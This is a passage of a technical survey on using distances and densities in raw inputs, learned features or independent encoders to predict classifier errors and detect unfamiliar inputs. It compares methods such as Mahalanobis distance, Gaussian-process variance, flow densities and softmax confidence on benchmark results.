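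In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the distance separated CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, with an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC here is the probability that a random house number scores as less familiar than a random CIFAR-10 photograph. The network's highest class probability gave 0.90. Two additions to the distance method raised the AUROC to 0.99. One slightly changes each test image in the direction that makes it score as more familiar, which separates the two groups further. The other combines distances from several layers of the network.

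For a network with 512 features, the covariance matrix takes about 1 megabyte, far less than the features a nearest-neighbour search must store. Researchers have also fitted such Gaussians to the hidden states of language models. But the AUROC above is for detecting images from another source, not for predicting errors on CIFAR-10.

### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process is a model that gives each prediction a variance, which is its own estimate of how uncertain the prediction is. It starts from a kernel k(a, b) that sets how strongly the answers at two inputs should be correlated. A common kernel is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. The variance at a test input x is:

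variance at x = k(x, x) − vᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ v

The list v holds the kernel values between x and each training input, K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, s² is the variance of the noise in the training answers, and I is the identity matrix. The formula doesn't include the training answers, so once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, the variance at x depends only on where x and the training inputs lie. This makes it a distance score.

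The variance falls when there are more training examples near x. If the noise variance is 1 and n training examples have x as their input, the variance is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one example and about 0.09 for ten.

Unlike a kernel density, the variance also depends on where the training examples are relative to each other. Suppose there is almost no noise and two training examples each lie one length scale from x. The variance is 0.35 if they are on opposite sides of x, but 0.63 if they are at the same point, because the second example then adds almost no information.

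When the training answers have no noise, there is also a bound on the error:

error at x ≤ B × √(variance at x)

B measures the size and roughness of the true function. Formally, it is the function's norm in the space of functions that the kernel generates. If B is 2 and the only training example is one length scale away from x, the error at x is at most 1.59. At two length scales the limit is 1.98, and it never exceeds 2 however far x is from the data.

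The smoothness bound keeps growing with distance, whereas the Gaussian-process bound levels off. Both depend on a constant that users rarely know. The Gaussian-process bound also needs a suitable kernel, because if the true function changes more abruptly than the kernel allows, the bound's constant, B, can be huge or infinite.

### When a generative model's density fails

The most direct way to estimate a density for images would be to train a neural network to do it. Deep generative models, which learn to produce new images like those in their training set, can do this. The idea of refusing to classify any input with a low estimated density dates to at least 1994.

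Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that density estimates can fail badly. They trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the density it assigned to new images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
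| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |

Glow, a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned a much higher density to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The gap in log density was about 1.08 bits for each of the 3,072 color values in an image, or about 3,300 bits per image. A filter that rejected low-density images would accept the house numbers and reject the CIFAR-10 photographs.

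The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and with a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging the densities of five Glow models made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

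Glow is a flow, which means it reversibly transforms an image into a list of numbers that follows a simple bell curve. The image's density is the density of that list multiplied by a factor for how much the transformation stretches or shrinks space around the image. This volume factor caused the high density of house numbers in Glow. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version in which the factor was the same for every image, house numbers still had the higher density.

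Nalisnick and colleagues favour the explanation that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation around them. The variance of the red values was 49.6 for SVHN and 61.9 for CIFAR-10 in the units they used. A mathematical approximation for the constant-volume model predicts a higher density for SVHN whatever the model's weights. They confirmed that reducing the contrast of images, which moves their pixel values towards grey, raises their density.

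In many dimensions, data unlike the training examples can have a higher density than the training examples themselves. Suppose the training data follow a Gaussian distribution with 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest where all the coordinates are 0, but a typical training example lies at a squared distance of about 3,072 from that point. Data with the same mean and half the variance lie at a squared distance of about 1,536, so their log density is higher by about (3,072 − 1,536)/2 = 768, although hardly any training examples are that close to the centre.

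Density also depends on how the data are represented. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is the same everywhere in that range, but the density of x² is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9. Exact densities computed from pixels can therefore rank images differently from exact densities computed in another representation.

Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, also found this failure in residual flows, a more recent type of flow. On the same pair of datasets, the AUROC was 0.084, so house numbers had the higher density about 92% of the time.

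Researchers have since proposed several corrections. One adjusts the density for how simple an image is. Another, called likelihood regret, measures how much an image's density increases when part of the model is refitted to that image alone. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that training the model on examples of unfamiliar images can also help, if such examples are available.

*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) warns that SVHN is misleading for evaluating generative models because of a distribution mismatch in the dataset. The mismatch is unlikely to explain the original failure, because the gap was large and the same effect appeared with images of clothing and handwritten digits.

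### Density of activation patterns

Ji and colleagues wanted a density score that predicts a classifier's errors using the classifier's own representation. They studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive (on) and output zero otherwise (off). All inputs that produce the same on-off pattern belong to one activation region, where the whole network is a single linear function.

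One could estimate the error in a region from the training examples that fall in it, but in a deep network most test inputs land in regions with no training examples at all. Ji and colleagues therefore counted examples in other regions too, with a weight that falls as the patterns become less alike:

weight = exp(−(number of units that differ)² / 2ρ²)

If ρ is 1, a training example whose pattern differs from the test input's in one unit has a weight of 0.61, and one that differs in three units has a weight of 0.01. Adding up these weights, and rescaling so that the total over all possible patterns is 1, gives the density P of the test input's region. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following bound then holds:

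expected error ≤ weighted training error + (1/P) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

N is the number of training examples. Both error terms in this formula are averages that also include similar regions, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to the test input alone. If the network fits its training set almost perfectly, the weighted training error is close to zero, and the ranking of test inputs depends almost entirely on density.

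With 42,500 training examples and δ = 0.001, the square root is about 0.0095. A region with a density of 0.1 gets a bound of about 0.095, and one with a density below 0.0095 gets a bound above 1, which is uninformative. A layer of 64 units has about 18 billion billion possible patterns whose densities sum to 1, so almost every region has an uninformative bound. Ji and colleagues describe the bound as loose and use it only to rank inputs. They also simplified it by using only the last ReLU layer.

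Rejecting the inputs with the highest bounds made classifiers more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, accuracy rose from 70% and 73% for two networks to about 90% for both. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 91–92% to 98–99%.

The gain of up to 20 percentage points on CIFAR-100 is an average over all thresholds, including those that reject nearly everything, so it doesn't mean that rejecting a small share of images adds 20 points. In the ten-image example used earlier to illustrate risk-coverage curves, the classifier gets 60% of the images right. Its accuracy rises to 67% if a user rejects only the farthest image, and averages 79% over the ten possible cut-offs.

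Ji and colleagues also compared several of the density scores described above. The table shows each score's AUROC for detecting misclassified images from the same source as the training data, in VGG16 and ResNet50 networks.

| Score | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-100, VGG16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound from activation patterns | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
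| Gaussian process on the network's features | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Distance to the nearest class (Lee and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Density from a residual flow | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The class distance was slightly worse than chance at finding ResNet50's errors, although it had separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs very well in Lee and colleagues' test. A cat that the network mistakes for a dog may have features close to those of the average dog, which would make its distance small. Ji and colleagues also got much lower results on Lee and colleagues' task, with an AUROC of 0.81 on VGG16 and 0.46 on ResNet50. They used different networks and chose all settings without seeing any unfamiliar images, and either difference could account for part of the gap.

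The activation-pattern bound was the most consistent of the four, but it depends on more than density. It uses the training labels through the weighted training error, and for each network Ji and colleagues chose the ρ and δ that best identified errors on a validation set.

Entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, did about as well without using the training data. It raised the average accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 90% and 92%, and it takes less computation. However, entropy requires a model that outputs probabilities. If a network predicts a single number, such as a price or an energy, entropy can't be used, but a bound based on the training data can still be computed.

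## Why learned features help in some cases and mislead in others

Training changes the distances between inputs in ways that can make them either useful or uninformative for predicting errors. In Janet and colleagues' chemistry experiments, distance in learned features separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones better than distance in hand-built descriptors. In Ji and colleagues' tests on photographs, distance to the nearest class average in one network's learned features identified that network's mistakes no better than chance.

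### Training shrinks directions that don't affect the answer

Suppose each input has two coordinates, a signal that determines the correct answer and a nuisance that has no effect on it. In animal photographs, the signal might be ear shape and the nuisance brightness. There is one training example, at (0, 0), and two test inputs.

| Test input (signal, nuisance) | Raw-input distance | Distance in a feature that keeps only the signal | Risk of error |
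|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | Low, because the signal matches the training example |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | Higher, because the correct answer may have changed |

Raw-input distance ranks the two the wrong way round, and the signal-only feature ranks them correctly.

The input at (0, 10) is safe only if the model also ignores brightness, because a model whose answer depends on brightness could still get it wrong. Training tends to remove that dependence when the same kinds of animal appear at many brightness levels, since brightness then doesn't help predict the label. The advantage of the model's own features over expert-chosen descriptors is that they reflect what this particular model responds to.

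Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, measured how many directions remain in each layer of an image classifier. Their method needs only the distances from each example to its two nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional space the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first, so the ratio of the two distances reveals the intrinsic dimension d:

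d = N / (ln ratio₁ + … + ln ratio_N)

Here N is the number of examples. If the logarithms average 0.05, the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, and d is 20.

Ansuini and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the representations in 14 networks trained on ImageNet. The dimension rose in the early layers, reaching 100 to 120 in most of the networks, and then fell. In the last hidden layer, which has 512 to 4,096 units, it was about 12 for the most accurate network and 25 for the least accurate. The dimension didn't follow this pattern in a network with random weights. It stayed high in the last hidden layer of a network trained on shuffled labels, which the network could only memorise.

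A training set of a given size covers a lower-dimensional space better. In the toy cube that gave the scaling law n^(−1/d), a million examples divide the cube into cells whose sides are 32% of the cube's side when d is 12, 58% when d is 25 and 88% when d is 110. When d is 110, hardly any test input has a usefully close training example.

Networks whose last hidden layer had a lower dimension also tended to make fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error. This fits Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that distance predicts errors better in more accurate networks. But the correlation is across whole networks, so it is only indirect evidence that distance in a compact representation ranks single images well by their risk of error.

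A network's final layer can compress images into very few dimensions. Bisla and colleagues cite work that put its effective dimension as low as 2 on CIFAR-10, using a different definition based on how much of the variation a few directions explain. Such a network has discarded almost everything about a photograph except what it needs to choose among ten labels.

### Feature collapse

Discarding a direction is harmful if the correct label depends on it. Suppose the second coordinate was 0 in every training photograph, so keeping it did not help the network during training, but the correct label at (0, 10) depends on it. The signal-only feature still gives a distance of 0, while the raw-input distance of 10 would have been a useful warning. We can't tell from a training set with no variation in the second coordinate whether that coordinate matters.

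A network can map clearly different inputs to nearly the same learned features, which researchers call feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network trained to separate two clusters of points in a plane. When given a grid of unrelated points, the network mapped the plane onto a single line and placed a point that had been far from both clusters on top of one of them.

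Some training methods push features together directly. Deep kernel learning, which van Amersfoort and colleagues study, places a Gaussian process on top of a network's learned features and trains both at once. Its objective penalises the logarithm of the determinant of the kernel matrix. For two inputs with almost no noise, the determinant is 1 − k², where k is the kernel value between their features. Moving the features from one length scale apart to a tenth of a length scale apart raises k from 0.61 to 0.995 and lowers the determinant from 0.63 to 0.01. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving the features of different inputs closer together.

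Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that ordinary classifiers, which have no such penalty, can also discard much of the input, because relying on a shortcut may improve their results on the training data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that distance in a supervised network's feature space measures whether an input produces atypical features, not whether it comes from a new source. Better distance formulas can't fix this mismatch. Only a few feature dimensions help detect unfamiliar inputs, and those dimensions typically can't be identified without examples of such inputs.

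### Networks that preserve distances

One response is to forbid the network from squeezing inputs together. For any two inputs x and x′ and a network f that computes the features, the requirement is:

a × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b × ‖x − x′‖

A function that maps inputs to features is bi-Lipschitz if the distance between the features of any two inputs is at least a times and at most b times the distance between the inputs, where a and b are positive constants. The lower limit a prevents different inputs from collapsing to the same features. The upper limit b stops a small change in the input from causing a large jump in the features. If a is 0.5 and b is 2, two inputs that are 10 units apart have features between 5 and 20 units apart.

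The lower limit also restricts useful shrinking. In the two-coordinate example, a feature that keeps the signal and divides the nuisance by ten puts (0, 10) at a distance of 1 and (3, 0) at a distance of 3, which is the right order. This feature satisfies the inequality with a = 0.1 and b = 1. With a = 0.5, the features of (0, 10) must lie at least 5 units from those of the training example, while those of (3, 0) can lie at most 3 units away, so the constraint forces the wrong ranking.

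Several methods build on this inequality:

- DUQ learns a centre for each class and uses the distance to the closest centre as its uncertainty. During training it penalises the network wherever the rate at which its output changes with the input departs from a fixed value.
- SNGP divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector, a step called spectral normalisation. It then puts an approximate Gaussian process on the features.
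- DDU also uses spectral normalisation, but it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class after training and uses the density as its score.
- DUE, which van Amersfoort and colleagues propose, combines spectral normalisation with a different approximation of the Gaussian process.

Spectral normalisation limits only how much a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The limit on shrinking comes from residual connections, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. If the correction changes by at most c times the change in the input, the distance between two outputs is between 1 − c and 1 + c times the distance between the inputs. These limits multiply from layer to layer. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, two inputs 1 unit apart could end up between about 0.001 and 58 units apart, so the guarantee can be very loose even if the network behaves well in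 practice.

The constraint seemed to help a great deal in tests on detecting unfamiliar images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep kernel methods on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each separated CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers. With the constraint, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.96 for one method and from 0.88 to 0.96 for the other. The networks with and without the constraint also had different architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

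They also found a weakness in SNGP's approximation of the Gaussian process. With a thousand training examples, its uncertainty was correctly large in a region with no data. With a million examples, its uncertainty in that region was indistinguishable from its uncertainty inside the data, although the region was still empty.

A model can also meet a definition of distance awareness even if its features collapse. *Density-Regression* (2024) defines a forecast as feature distance-aware if its uncertainty reflects the distance between the test input's features and the training features. A network that maps a new animal onto the features of a dog could meet this definition and still assign the animal low uncertainty.

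### Distance-preserving networks as predictors of error

A method can separate house numbers from photographs without any information about the classifier's mistakes, so Postels and colleagues tested whether these methods could rank right and wrong predictions under distribution shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on versions of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label every pixel of simulated driving scenes recorded at midday, and tested them as the sun went down and rain increased.

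The table shows the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions. Entropy, the ensemble and dropout are baselines that don't measure distance from the training data.

| Method | Basis of the score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Class probabilities | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Ensemble | Several networks | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
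| Dropout | Repeated runs of one network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| SNGP | Gaussian process on constrained features | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| DUQ | Distance to a class centre | 0.77 | Training failed | Training failed |
| DDU | Density of constrained features | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MIR | Density of features that can reconstruct the input | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

DDU, which relies purely on density in distance-preserving features, gave the worst results. On the driving scenes, the pixels it scored as familiar were slightly more likely to be wrong than those it scored as unfamiliar. SNGP did best among the single-pass methods in the table. Postels and colleagues describe it as the only one that consistently beat entropy, although the two tied on the driving scenes. It is also the one that takes its uncertainty from the distribution of its predictions, not from the position of the features alone.

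In networks that Postels and colleagues trained on handwritten digits and tested on rotated digits, a stronger distance-preserving constraint did not reliably give a better score, which suggests that preserving distance is not what matters. The rank correlation between the strength of the constraint and the quality of the score was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.43 for DDU and 0.61 for SNGP. The only clear positive relation was for MIR, at 0.96. MIR adds a second network that must rebuild the image from the features, so the features have to keep information about the input, but it doesn't preserve distances.

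Postels and colleagues suggest that the constraint fails because it ties feature distances to straight-line pixel distances between images, which mean little for photographs. This is consistent with how poorly pixel distance separates cats from electric fans. They also point out that features contain information unrelated to correctness, so a model can still be right about an input with unusual features.

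These results are strong evidence against using distance-preserving features alone to predict errors. But they come from image tasks, where raw distance is least informative. Raw distance is more informative in a table of well-chosen physical measurements, so a network that preserves it might do better there.

### Mistakes that land in the wrong cluster

A network can also map an ordinary input to the wrong part of feature space. Suppose the average dog and the average cat are 5 units apart in learned features, and a typical image lies 1 unit from its class average. A cat mapped to a point 1 unit from the average dog gets a distance score of 1, the same as a typical dog. A cat mapped halfway between the two averages gets a score of 2.5. The score therefore flags the cat that the network classifies with low confidence but misses the one it labels a dog with high confidence.

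A regression model can make the same mistake. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this mistake reduces accuracy. They studied models that predict how the activity of a cell's genes changes when an experimenter turns down one gene, and measured accuracy as the correlation, across genes, between the predicted and observed changes. The models predicted the effect of turning down RPL6 well, because the training data included related genes with similar effects. They predicted badly for SNAPC5, whose effect was far from every training example.

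Zhang and colleagues computed the distance from the observed response to the nearest training response. Accuracy fell as this distance rose, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 in absolute value. But a user can't compute this distance before running the experiment. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the observed response with the model's own prediction, which may be wrong, the correlation fell only to 0.81. In this case, errors in the predictions did little to weaken the link between distance and accuracy.

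Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, propose a remedy for classifiers. They argue that training concentrates the differences between classes in a limited set of directions, which dominate any distance computed over all the features. A misplaced cat looks like a dog in exactly those directions. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect the last-hidden-layer features of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
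2. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, and remove them.
3. For a test image, take the directions that are left (256 of the 768 in one of their networks) and measure the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class.

The misplaced cat may then stand out because it differs from dogs in details that the network barely uses to choose a label. This is consistent with the two-coordinate example, since a direction can be useless for telling dogs from cats and still have a typical range among dogs.

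The distance has to be measured to training images of the predicted class. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, distance to training images of any class became less useful, and for one network, combining it with the network's confidence worked worse than using confidence alone. Distance to the predicted class still helped for every network tested.

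### Training examples are packed too tightly

Distances in learned features are also biased because the network adjusted those features to fit the training examples. It can pull even unusual training images close to their class average. New images from the same source tend to lie farther from that average because the network was not fitted to them.

Suppose 95% of the training images lie within 1.6 units of their class average, while new images lie 2 units away on average. A cut-off of 1.6, meant to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, would reject most of the new images. The cross-validation that sets the threshold for the area of applicability doesn't fix this, because the network has trained on every group.

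The remedy is to measure distance from examples held out of training. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and used another 1,000 only as reference points. The centre of each class was computed from the features of the 931 reference images that the network classified correctly. Distance to the centre of the predicted class detected errors on the test set with an AUROC of 0.82. The experiment used a single training run and didn't repeat the test with training images as the reference, so it doesn't show how much holding images out improved the score.

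Holding out reference points works well for class centres, which need few examples, but less well for nearest-neighbour distance, because a small reference set makes the distances longer, as happened with the sample that Hu and colleagues stored. Shin and Kim avoid this problem by keeping the training images as neighbours and using held-out images only to interpret the result. They report the share of correctly classified validation images that lie at least as far from the training data as the test image does. If a distance of 2 is common among those validation images, a test image at that distance counts as ordinary even though few training images lie that far out.

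This corrects the cut-off but not necessarily the ranking. If the network has memorised a cat mislabelled as a dog and placed it among the dogs, other misplaced cats will still be close to it. Keeping only correctly classified training images doesn't help, because the network gives the memorised image its recorded label, so it counts as correct.

### Whose features to use

An independent encoder is a network that had no part in making the prediction, usually a large pretrained one with its weights left unchanged. Many are self-supervised, meaning they train on unlabelled images, so they are less likely to discard details irrelevant to one set of labels.

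Such features do well at spotting unfamiliar images. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested nearest-neighbour distance on fine-grained categories, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The method wrongly accepted 17% of unfamiliar images with features from DINOv2, a self-supervised network, and 30% with features from CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Features from networks trained on ImageNet labels did far worse than either.

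Predicting errors is a different task, for which the independent encoder needs information about the model. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) show this most clearly in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*. They trained networks to outline the prostate or the hippocampus (a part of the brain) in MRI scans from one site and tested them on scans from others. For each test scan, they computed the Mahalanobis distance to the training scans in the features of a frozen encoder, then checked how well the distance ranked the scans by outline quality.

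Both the encoder and its input varied. DINOv3 was trained on general images, RadDINO on radiology images, and 3DINO on three-dimensional scans. Each number is the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100, which measures how much worse a ranking was than a perfect one. The numbers are averages within sites, and lower is better.

| What the features describe | DINOv3 | RadDINO | 3DINO |
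|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 5.10 | 5.30 | 6.45 |
| Whole image with the predicted outline marked | 5.20 | 5.60 | 6.20 |
| Only the area inside the predicted outline | 3.20 | 3.10 | 3.50 |
| Only that area, with the outline marked | 2.60 | 3.05 | 3.40 |

Restricting the features to the predicted area helped every encoder much more than switching encoders did. Whole-image features describe how a scan looks, which is strongly related to the site it came from but only weakly related to whether the outline is right. Training the encoder on medical images gave no clear advantage.

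A few hand-built descriptors did about as well as the best encoder. Joham and colleagues described the shape of each predicted outline with 6 to 11 numbers, such as its flatness and largest diameter, and the distance in these numbers scored 2.70. When they ranked scans from all sites together, shape did better than DINOv3 for the prostate (1.4 against 3.8, where lower is better), where the scanners and their settings had changed. DINOv3 did better for the hippocampus (2.2 against 2.9), where the patients had changed. This is probably because a new scanner doesn't alter the true shape of an organ, so an odd outline indicates a mistake, whereas a correct outline may also look odd in older patients or those with Alzheimer's disease.

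Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compared three methods of rejecting images on which a model that finds people in photographs may have missed someone. One method uses the model's own features, one uses an independent encoder's, and one uses both. The researchers set every threshold to allow 5% false alarms and measured the share of people that the model found in the accepted images. With no images rejected, the model found 64.3% of people.

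| Method | Ordinary photographs | Average over six shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours in the model's own features | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| Classifier on DINO features alone | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| Trained comparison of both sets of features | 84.5% | 34.2% |

The third method trains a network to map both sets of features into one space, where they should point in similar directions if the model found everyone. Its large lead on ordinary photographs comes partly from training on tens of thousands of images labelled by whether the model had failed, which the nearest-neighbour score didn't use. Most of the lead disappeared on the shifted sets, which include cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, and nearest neighbours did better on sketches and handmade objects. A score trained on known failures may learn patterns that are specific to one kind of image.

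Self-supervision can also make a model's own features more useful for predicting errors. Postels and colleagues tested a network that first learned to recognise altered copies of the same image and only then learned the labels. The density of its features separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.79 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on corrupted CIFAR-100, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for DDU. Its pretraining was longer and more varied, so self-supervision is only one possible cause of the difference.

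An independent encoder may discard information that matters. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports this problem in a study of five frozen encoders. If the features of a chest X-ray with a tiny lesion match those of a healthy one, the distance between them will be small even if a radiologist sees a large difference.

The choice of encoder sometimes hardly matters, as in Zhang and colleagues' gene models. They attached the same type of prediction network to three different pretrained encoders, and each time accuracy fell with distance from the training data along a curve of the same shape. They traced the limit to the prediction network, whose first layer passes on information in only 4 to 32 useful directions. The training data fixes those directions, so the model predicts poorly for an input whose effect needs others, whichever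 encoder is used.

There is less direct evidence about which layer to use. Early layers keep more detail, but Ansuini and colleagues found the highest intrinsic dimensions there, so training examples cover those representations thinly. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty computed from the last layer with that computed from the whole network. The last-layer version amounts to a Gaussian process on the learned features, so its variance is a kind of distance score. The two were about equally good across regression, classification and language tasks, and the last-layer version needed much less computation. Others have claimed that it misses uncertainty arising in earlier layers, or that last-layer features overfit the training data. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that these problems usually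 have little effect, but the results concern Gaussian-process variance, not nearest-neighbour distance.

### When to expect each distance to work best

Distances computed on raw inputs or hand-built descriptors should predict error better than distances between learned features when a few known quantities determine the answer and the test inputs differ from the training data in those quantities. They are also safer when the training data barely vary in some direction that could matter later, because training does not require a network to preserve that direction. Learned features should work better when most of the variation between inputs is irrelevant to the answer, as it is between photographs.

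Distance in the model's own learned features should predict error best when the model is accurate, the irrelevant variation in the test inputs already occurs in the training set, and errors come mainly from sparse training data. Learned features suit regression problems like Janet and colleagues' because there are no class clusters where a misplaced input could land. For classifiers, the distance is more likely to add useful information if it leaves out the directions that separate the classes and is measured to training examples of the predicted class.

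An independent encoder should work best when new inputs may contain things the model never had to represent. It needs to be sensitive to the details that decide the answer, and its features should describe the model's output as well as the input. Users who can't see inside the model can use only an independent encoder or hand-built descriptors of the output.

Users who have held-out inputs with known errors can check for collapse directly. They can take the inputs that are close to the training data in the model's own features and split them by their distance from the training data in an independent encoder's features. If the model makes clearly more errors on the inputs that are far away in the encoder's features, its own features have discarded relevant information, and the independent distance is worth adding.

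## Distance scores compared with the model's own confidence

A classifier already gives a probability with its answer, and using it takes almost no extra computation. A distance score is therefore worth computing only if it catches errors that the probability misses. Regression models such as Janet and colleagues' do not output such a probability, so chemists compare distance with ensembles and dropout instead.

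### The maximum softmax probability

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

probability of class k = exp(logit of class k) / (sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

If the logits are 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts "dog", and its maximum softmax probability is 0.84.

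Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the model's own confidence as the baseline that other warning scores should beat. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.87 on CIFAR-100, and 0.82 for a simple model that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

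The probability ranks answers well even though it is a poor estimate of the chance of being right. On the CIFAR-10 images that the network got wrong, its average confidence was 80%. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) shows how both can be true with a simulation of two models that give identical answers. One reports the true probability p that its answer is right, and the other reports 0.9 + 0.1 × p. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the first reports 0.30 and the second 0.93. Both put the answers in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.82.

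### Spotting foreign inputs and spotting errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to detect both wrong answers and inputs from a source other than the training data. Many researchers test a score only on such inputs and assume it will also detect wrong answers.

A model can be unsure about an input close to its training data and confident about one far from it. Suppose a training set contains 200 photographs of grey, wolf-like animals in snow, 110 labelled "dog" and 90 labelled "wolf". A new photograph of this kind is very close to the training data, but even the best possible answer, "dog", will differ from its label 45% of the time. A distance score still ranks the photograph as safer than an easily recognised pencil sketch that is farther from the training data.

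Nearest-neighbour distance ignores labels, so it can't detect that an input is ambiguous. The softmax probability can, because training rewards a network for matching the mix of labels it sees. If about 55% of the labels for similar inputs are "dog", a network that has learned this mix gives "dog" a probability of about 0.55. A network that has memorised the individual labels may still be overconfident.

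Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much the difference between the tasks matters. They combined ordinary test images with 27 sets of foreign images, which contained new classes, altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) or adversarial attacks (small changes computed to fool a network). Because they knew which images were foreign, they could simulate a perfect detector that rejects every foreign image and accepts the rest.

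Even this detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors in the tests with new classes, and it caught fewer on altered images and attacks. It also rejected many correct answers on altered images. One of the tested networks was right on 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and on 80.4% when their brightness was doubled. On 1,000 originals and 1,000 bright copies, it would make 63 and 196 errors. A detector that rejected every bright copy and no originals would catch 76% of these errors, but 804 of its 1,000 rejections would be correct answers.

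Guérin and colleagues then compared six real scores on detecting errors and on detecting foreign inputs, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which rejects an input whose features fall outside the ranges seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of foreign inputs.

### Benchmarks that count errors

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested scores from several research fields on the same task of detecting a model's wrong answers. They used six image datasets and several kinds of shift, including corrupted images, unseen sub-types of known classes (such as a breed of ape missing from the training set) and entirely new classes, where every answer is wrong.

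Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted images averaged over all cut-offs. The table multiplies it by 1,000, so 14.2 means an average error of 1.42%, and lower is better. The distance is the Mahalanobis distance in the features of a vision transformer (a type of image network) pretrained on ImageNet.

| Test images | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
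|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, same source as training | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen sub-types | 70.0 | 158 |
| Wildlife cameras, same source as training | 86.1 | 188 |
| CIFAR-100 plus CIFAR-10 images as new classes | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 plus house numbers as new classes | 456 | 470 |
| House numbers plus digits left out of training | 147 | 124 |

The softmax probability was better than distance on all 12 test sets without new classes. Distance was better on most of the sets with new classes, although it did worse than softmax when a network trained on CIFAR images was tested on house numbers. No method in the study beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of shifts.

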